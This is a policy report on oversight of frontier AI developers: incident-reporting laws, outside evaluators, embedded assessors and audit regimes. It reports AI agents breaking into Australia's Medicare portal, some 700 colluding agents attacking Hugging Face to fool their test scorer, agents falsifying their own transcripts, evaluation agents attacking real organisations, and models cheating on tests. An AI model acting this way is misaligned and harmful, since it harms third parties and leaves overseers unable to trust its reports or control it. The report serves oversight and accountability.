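| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
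| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Learning of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
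| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | Same | Same |

Developers' reporting duties also depend on what counts as a critical safety incident, which California and New York both define narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, if either leads to death or injury. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

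If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the theft in either state, but the EU code would require it to do so within five days.

The reports also differ in content. California's reporting form covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. EU signatories must also set out the harm, the chain of events and their response, and later add a root cause analysis. They update unresolved cases every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

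### The Medicare breach under each regime

The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then broke into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). It ran instructions on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

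According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August during a review of past agent activity. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after discovering it. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributes the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

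SB 53 was in force, but the publicly known facts don't meet its definition of a reportable incident. There were no reports of injuries or of damage near $1 billion, and the agent got around the portal's defences rather than OpenAI's monitoring. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 26 August to tell California. New York's law, which uses the same definition, was not yet in force. It probably would not have covered the breach either, but if it had applied, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 14 August.

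The EU code fits better, because it covers the whole life of a model and an intrusion into a government server is a cybersecurity breach. It is debatable whether this breach was serious, as Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described its impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It is also unclear whether the agent's model fell under the AI Act, or whether an incident with no known victim in the EU counts. If the code did apply, OpenAI's first report was due on 16 August, 25 days before it contacted Australia.

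That report would have gone to Brussels. California could have passed a report on to the federal government or state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. OpenAI could therefore have complied with all four instruments without telling Australia anything. The Australian government hopes to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, and a duty to directly notify the owner of an affected system would be an obvious part of it.

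All the deadlines start when the developer discovers the breach, so the 54 days before OpenAI discovered this one would not have counted under any of them. This gives developers an incentive not to look for breaches, because a company that never searches its logs may never have anything to report. The victim may not notice either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

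OpenAI also sent its notice to a public inbox for reports of security flaws. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. New York will have three contacts at each large developer. Each government could likewise give developers a contact who answers at any hour.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The indicators cover how each company built its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release.

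The fall in the average may partly reflect changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The index also doesn't measure compliance with the new laws. SB 53 doesn't cover disclosure of training data, so a developer could comply with it fully and still score badly. Because the index is based on public information, it can't show how candid a company is with its regulator.

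The evidence on the OECD scheme is thinner. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records 19 companies in the first batch of reports in April 2025, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now gives a total of 25 reports for the first round. In an OECD paper, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 submissions to see how organisations identify and manage risks. They described practices without ranking the companies. Because they worked from the companies' own answers, their paper is better evidence of what companies are willing to claim than of what they do. Participants told the Japanese ministry that preparing a report had benefits inside their organisations, which may be the scheme's most reliable effect so far.

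### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator what a company left out of its reports. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing their shares. The company then dropped these terms. The next month, current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they complained that companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

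SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, an employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof is a strong protection because an employer can usually come up with another reason for firing someone.

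SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. It would have given little help to an OpenAI employee who emailed the Australian government in August, because that government is not a protected recipient and the breach probably fell short of a catastrophic risk.

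The RAISE Act has no section on protecting employees. The EU code lists a ban on retaliation as one example of a healthy attitude to risk, which is weaker than a separate commitment. General EU whistleblower law also applies. The code's drafters asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous reports, and the office has since opened one for whistleblowers.

### What should stay secret

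Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Publishing a full account of the Medicare breach before Services Australia had repaired the server would have shown hackers how to repeat it. Reports on biological tests could contain steps that help someone make a weapon, and details of a model's design could help a rival with worse safeguards. People may also admit mistakes more readily in confidence, which is why NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots.

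Security researchers usually tell a system's owner about a flaw at once and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days for a repair. OpenAI's email to Services Australia resembled such a warning, but OpenAI sent it a month after discovering the problem, and its agent had already exploited the flaw.

A developer could similarly publish a redacted version of its safety report and file the full one with a regulator. The public version would give the results, the decision and the reasons for it, and mark each redaction. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have announced in August that an agent had broken into a government server during a test, without naming the server or the technique, while Services Australia received the logs.

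Existing rules provide only parts of this. California makes developers explain their redactions but lets them keep the unredacted version to themselves, so a regulator may never check whether a supposed trade secret is really an embarrassing test result. The EU's AI Office gets a fuller file, but the public is entitled to less than in California. A law that combined California's duty to publish with the EU's confidential filing would answer most objections that disclosure helps hackers and rivals.

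The regulator would still have an archive of every developer's worst weaknesses, which would attract spies. It would need good security and enough experts to understand the material. The EU code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

Governments sometimes prefer secrecy too. The Australian emails show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the public heard about it two weeks after the company's notice. A fixed date for publishing a summary would limit how long a developer or government could wait.

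## What outside evaluators can see and test

Outside evaluators can check what a developer discloses about its model by testing the model themselves, but only as far as their access allows. Most of these evaluators work for government institutes or a few small nonprofits, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce.

### From agreement to release

When a developer asks outside evaluators to test, for example, whether its new model can break into company networks, the two sides first agree on the scope, which covers the question, the model version, the dates, and what the evaluators may publish. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, the French evaluation institute, that evaluators should first establish which decision their work will inform and what results would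 change it. If no result could delay the release, the developer may be paying mainly for good publicity.

The developer then screens the evaluators, agrees confidentiality terms and gives them access. Testing takes skill, because a capable model can fail if it has the wrong tools or too little time. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the transcripts of what the model did as well as the scores.

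A short test can miss a rare success. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that breaks into a system in 2% of its attempts has a 55% chance of failing all 30 attempts in a test. An attacker who can make 200 attempts with the same model has a 98% chance of getting in.

After testing, the developer reads a draft, corrects mistakes and asks for redactions. The evaluators then publish what the agreement allows. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that they explain their purpose and method but withhold material that would help attackers, such as details of how they bypassed a safeguard.

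The developer usually still decides whether to release the model. It can add safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway, unless a regulator such as the EU's AI Office steps in. Evaluators who deliver their results before that decision have a much better chance of influencing it.

### What each level of access can support

| Access | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
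| Ordinary queries to a released model | The model can do something harmful, or a particular method gets past its safeguards | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | The model's underlying ability and, by comparison, how much the safeguards help | Whether more time or better tools would reveal greater ability |
| Internal records and staff interviews | Whether the company's safety argument matches its evidence | Whether the company left out important records |
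| A place inside the company | How models behave during training and internal use, and whether the company's controls work | Anything outside the agreed scope |

If the public version of a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an evaluator can't tell whether the model is able to help. Testing a version without the safeguards helps to answer that. The evaluator must still test the public version, because customers will use it and an attacker may get past its safeguards.

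METR has done several reviews based on internal records. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received Anthropic's unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could use more analysis in places. For an earlier review, METR also used written answers and interviews with key employees. A reviewer with this access can catch a weak argument but might not learn about a failed test that nobody mentioned.

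Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version shortly before release is too late, because the model could cause serious harm while the company is using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Apollo wants embedded access for itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incidents of 2026 support it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

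### The British and American institutes

Governments have a reason to do some of this testing themselves, because state evaluators can use secret intelligence about threats that a nonprofit would never see, as UK AISI pointed out in 2024. UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release that year. In 2026, UK AISI tested models including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

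UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements for most of this and cannot make a developer hand over a model, but it needs no permission to test models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, UK AISI and the American institute published a joint assessment of one such model, China's Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. However, downloading a model doesn't reveal how its developer trained or monitored it.

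The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST and known as the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It works with companies on testing and voluntary standards. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CIO Dive reports that NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, then took the announcement down. Earlier agreements covered Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

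On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a separate process for cyber capabilities. The order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified method for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

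Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can work with the government to choose those partners, which would use the early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order does not name CAISI and requires only consultation with NIST, although Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the new process may build on CAISI's tests. It's odd to give the government's specialist AI testers such a minor role, even if the NSA knows far more about hacking.

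The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. A company that got a bad result could therefore release its model without breaking the order. However, the June directive against Anthropic showed that the government has other ways to intervene. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the leading American developers to take part, if only to avoid stricter regulation later. It also warns that other models may soon have the same cyber capabilities, and their developers may not volunteer.

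### The international network

Government testers have had an international network since November 2024, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

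The network's members seem to decide by agreement rather than by vote. They share methods, test models together and write guidance, but the network cannot order a developer to cooperate or a government to follow its advice.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint exercise in October and November 2024 to try out the testing process. According to the network, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual general knowledge. They ran the tests on two software platforms and recorded every choice that might affect the score, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long those answers could be. This let them compare their methods and discuss how the differences affected the results.

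Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The members tested two models with downloadable weights in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI model that graded the answers didn't always agree with human reviewers, so an institute that relied on it alone could have misjudged how safe a model was in some languages.

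In its third exercise, the network moved on to agents, testing them for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. It published the results in July 2025. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The members focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on the scores, because agent testing was still new.

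These exercises help institutes prepare to compare results across borders. If one institute gives an agent ten times as much computing power as another, a difference in their scores may have little to do with the model. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so they didn't show whether ten governments could get access to a secret frontier model and agree on what to do about it.

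The network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. The document explains to third-party evaluators how to define a test's objective, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and keep usable records (NAAIMES, 2026). The members plan further guidance on agents.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside look at a frontier developer in 2026 came after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of its computing services for the analysis.

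OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had used, and about 1,300 unredacted transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, or search OpenAI's systems directly.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were taking a test that included impossible tasks and wanted to fool the program that scored it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their instructions but thought it would help the group.

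The transcripts were not fully reliable. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% had falsified small parts of them. The investigators found only obvious, small-scale tests of falsification, but they could not rule out better-hidden changes.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added nearly 1,200, chosen to cover the agents that had used the message board. This gave the investigators a bit over 90% of the agents' message board activity from the main week of the incident, and they substantially expanded and revised their report. If the same investigators had written it after only two days, they would have had much weaker evidence.

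The three investigators couldn't read all this material, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors and expected that others remained. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. For future investigations, a model from another company would be a sensible second check.

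The agreement with OpenAI excluded some of the most important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The report therefore doesn't show that the problem is solved. OpenAI also redacted some information about the research model's training and use. The investigators said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months.

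### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer while it trains and uses its models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them in. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who spoke of "employee-like access", said his company would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive such access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives the terms. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic's staff can share almost everything with them, excluding user data, legal matters and model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, although Anthropic can ask it to redact information in a few categories defined in advance.

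OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November.

| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Employee-like access for six people |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Safety practices, including how Anthropic builds and deploys its models | Anthropic pays for the work |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
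| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a planned second assessment covers monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

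OpenAI's programme is much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and any request for more access. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't approved, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships.

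By early December, Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise, and OpenAI had agreed to a set of pilots that fell short of what it had promised. Given their timetables, Apollo and Transluce are unlikely to publish full results before 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) judges OpenAI similarly in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He praises its choice of partners but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

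### Who controls the findings

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce can tell readers if the removals seriously affected its conclusions, and will list which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, but it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing something it learned from an employee, unless it can establish the same fact independently. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or commercial reasons, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says the company agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

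These rights are valuable because it is much better for readers to know that something has been left out. A more serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of those, so the public will learn least about the kind of model that caused the most trouble, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

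Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak, and that fear limits what evaluators can learn from them, whoever is right about the dismissals.

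Money can compromise an evaluator too. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for such assessments, and can afford to refuse it because it recently raised about $71 million in commitments. Anthropic does pay Accenture for its evaluation, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its managers still have a reason to keep a valuable partner happy. A group of evaluators has called for a ban on such commercial ties.

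All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent, though some proposals would require developers to accept embedded evaluators. A legal right of access would prevent a company from ending an investigation it found awkward, but would not by itself provide enough qualified evaluators or settle what they may publish.

### Safe testing and the British plan

Developers have some reason to be careful about access, because outside testing can also go wrong. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Its later investigation examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack on the software supply chain. The institute has since tightened the security of its evaluations and says more work remains. Also in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access publicly available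 models.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which UK AISI published on 12 October, describes the emerging challenges for frontier developers, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how the institute will work with industry and others to develop them. UK AISI is well placed to do this because a developer normally sees only its own mistakes, while the institute tests models from several companies and has attacked their internal monitoring systems to look for weaknesses.

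The institute will also need permission to run its tests from the same companies it asks to improve their practices, so it may be reluctant to propose anything they strongly dislike. This reluctance would be easier to spot if the institute published its reasons for dropping a proposal. The plan creates no legal duties, but if the proposed practices are specific enough, auditors could check companies against them.

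## Independent audits of frontier developers

Model testers find out what a model can do, while auditors check whether the company has followed its rules. Auditors may run some tests, but they spend much of their time reading records, questioning staff and comparing what they find with the rules. Because they judge compliance, a company can do well in an audit with a very dangerous model, or badly with a harmless one that it never checked.

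### The parts of an audit

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that staff will test each new model for cyberattack ability before anyone in the company uses it, and that a senior manager will then approve its use. These promises are the audit's criteria. They are clear about the order of events but not about how demanding the test must be, so an auditor can object to a missing test more easily than to a feeble one. (The audit behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same parts, but its criteria concern the management system.)

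The evidence would include test logs, the model version, the manager's approval and the date when staff first used the model. A log that the auditor takes directly from the company's systems is better evidence than a spreadsheet prepared for the audit, and both are better than a manager's statement. Auditors usually have to check a sample. If the company has 40 internal models and skipped the test for one of them, an auditor who picks five at random has a one-in-eight chance of picking that model.

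The auditor then gives an opinion. Financial auditors can approve the accounts, approve them except for a stated problem, reject them, or decline to give an opinion because they couldn't get enough evidence. If a developer refuses to show an AI auditor its test logs, the auditor should also be able to decline to give an opinion, and should do so publicly.

The opinion comes with a level of assurance, which is the auditor's degree of confidence in it. Accountants distinguish two levels, neither of which is a guarantee. "Limited" assurance means the auditor has done some checks and found nothing wrong. "Reasonable" assurance means the auditor has done enough work to say that the accounts are right.

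Finally, an audit needs follow-up. The company fixes the problems, the auditor returns to check, and a board or regulator learns of any the company hasn't fixed. An audit opinion on a frontier developer also goes out of date quickly, because a new tool or a weaker filter can change the risk within days.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of assurance for AI companies. The paper has more than 40 authors, led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI audits. Some of the others work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits. They have a stake in the idea, though they are frank about what each kind of audit would miss.

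They want auditors to look at the whole company. Auditing only a well-behaved public chatbot could miss a riskier research model with more permissions. A company might guard its public service carefully but leave its model weights exposed, and a thief who copied the weights could ignore the service's safeguards. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, for example when software gives a model a harmful task in steps that each look harmless.

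The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are the authors' loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, some with safeguards off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that need skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment |
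| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; $1 million or more | Some access to models' internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; differences between the audited and the deployed model | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; a right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
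| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also report repeating the company's own tests and confirming that it followed its release procedure. That is a much better basis for trusting the company, though the auditor would still assume that nobody was trying to deceive them.

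Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In December 2025, they found that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

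The evaluators embedded at developers in autumn 2026 have made some progress up this scale. METR's access at Anthropic is broad enough for much of an AAL-2 audit, although METR has not yet published an opinion based on it. OpenAI's pilots are narrower and seem closer to AAL-1, with some deeper access.

Finding auditors with the right skills and persuading companies to let them in will be harder than paying for audits. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of it, so cost is unlikely to prevent large developers from being audited.

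### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require no audits. Illinois took much of the rest of its law from those two acts.

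The audit duty applies to large frontier developers. It starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the Illinois law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), published before the signing, puts the revenue threshold at $500 million. According to the same article, the developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, publish a redacted version, and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

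Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift away from relying on companies' own accounts of their compliance. This is an improvement, but the companies still write most of the criteria. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer's framework must address subjects such as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the internal use of models. An auditor can object if the framework omits a required subject or if staff don't follow it. But as with ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor has no common limit against which to judge the developer's thresholds.

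The audits could be useful well beyond Illinois. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states' laws together work as a national standard, because developers offer the same models nationwide. A Californian could read the published report and learn about the same company and much the same safeguards as a reader in Illinois.

### California decides who counts as an auditor

California has started by legislating on auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September, neither of which requires developers to undergo an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes his bill, SB 813, as a voluntary and flexible framework.

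Under the signed text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations". Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. Applicants must show that they can assess AI risks, employ people with enough technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest, and must tell the agency which tests and methods they propose to use. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria, along with procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that misleads people, loses its independence or has poor cybersecurity.

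Each designated organisation will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. It doesn't have to publish its findings about any developer, so the public may not learn what they are.

An audit gives a developer only a modest legal benefit. If somebody sues the developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could show a jury a favourable report, but the victim could reply that the auditor never examined the system that caused the harm.

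CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive drafts, includes an early version under which a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature was right to drop this presumption when nobody had agreed on what a certificate should require, but developers now have less reason to volunteer.

Other changes weakened the audits themselves. An earlier version of the bill defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, effectiveness, reliability or security under state law. In the signed version, the audit concerns the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A July analysis by a California State Assembly committee also described a standards commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but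 the signed version includes neither.

The companion law, AB 1405, requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Registered auditors must give the client a signed report, must not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, and must turn down work if their interests would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants, who already answer to their own board, are exempt from some of these rules if they meet certain conditions.

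The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5–10 million a year to run. If only 20 auditors registered, each would have to pay $250,000 a year to cover even the lower figure, so the state may have to subsidise the register until the market grows.

| Law | What it requires | Who selects the auditor | What it makes available | What the developer gains |
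|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | The developer | A redacted audit report for the public; copies for state agencies | Compliance with the Act |
| California SB 813 | State criteria by 2028; audits remain voluntary | The developer, which can choose an organisation designated by the state | Public criteria for auditors; auditors' yearly reports to the state on methods and funding | Some evidence of care in a lawsuit |
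| California AB 1405 | Registration of anyone selling covered audits from 2029 | The developer, from the register | Auditors' details on a public register | No separate legal benefit |

In all three laws, the developer can choose its auditor and pay the bill.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Auditors who depend on a client for income have a reason to please it. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. A single scandal can't show how much payment arrangements matter, because other auditors with similar contracts did honest work. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence.

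Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to run a two-year trial of a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

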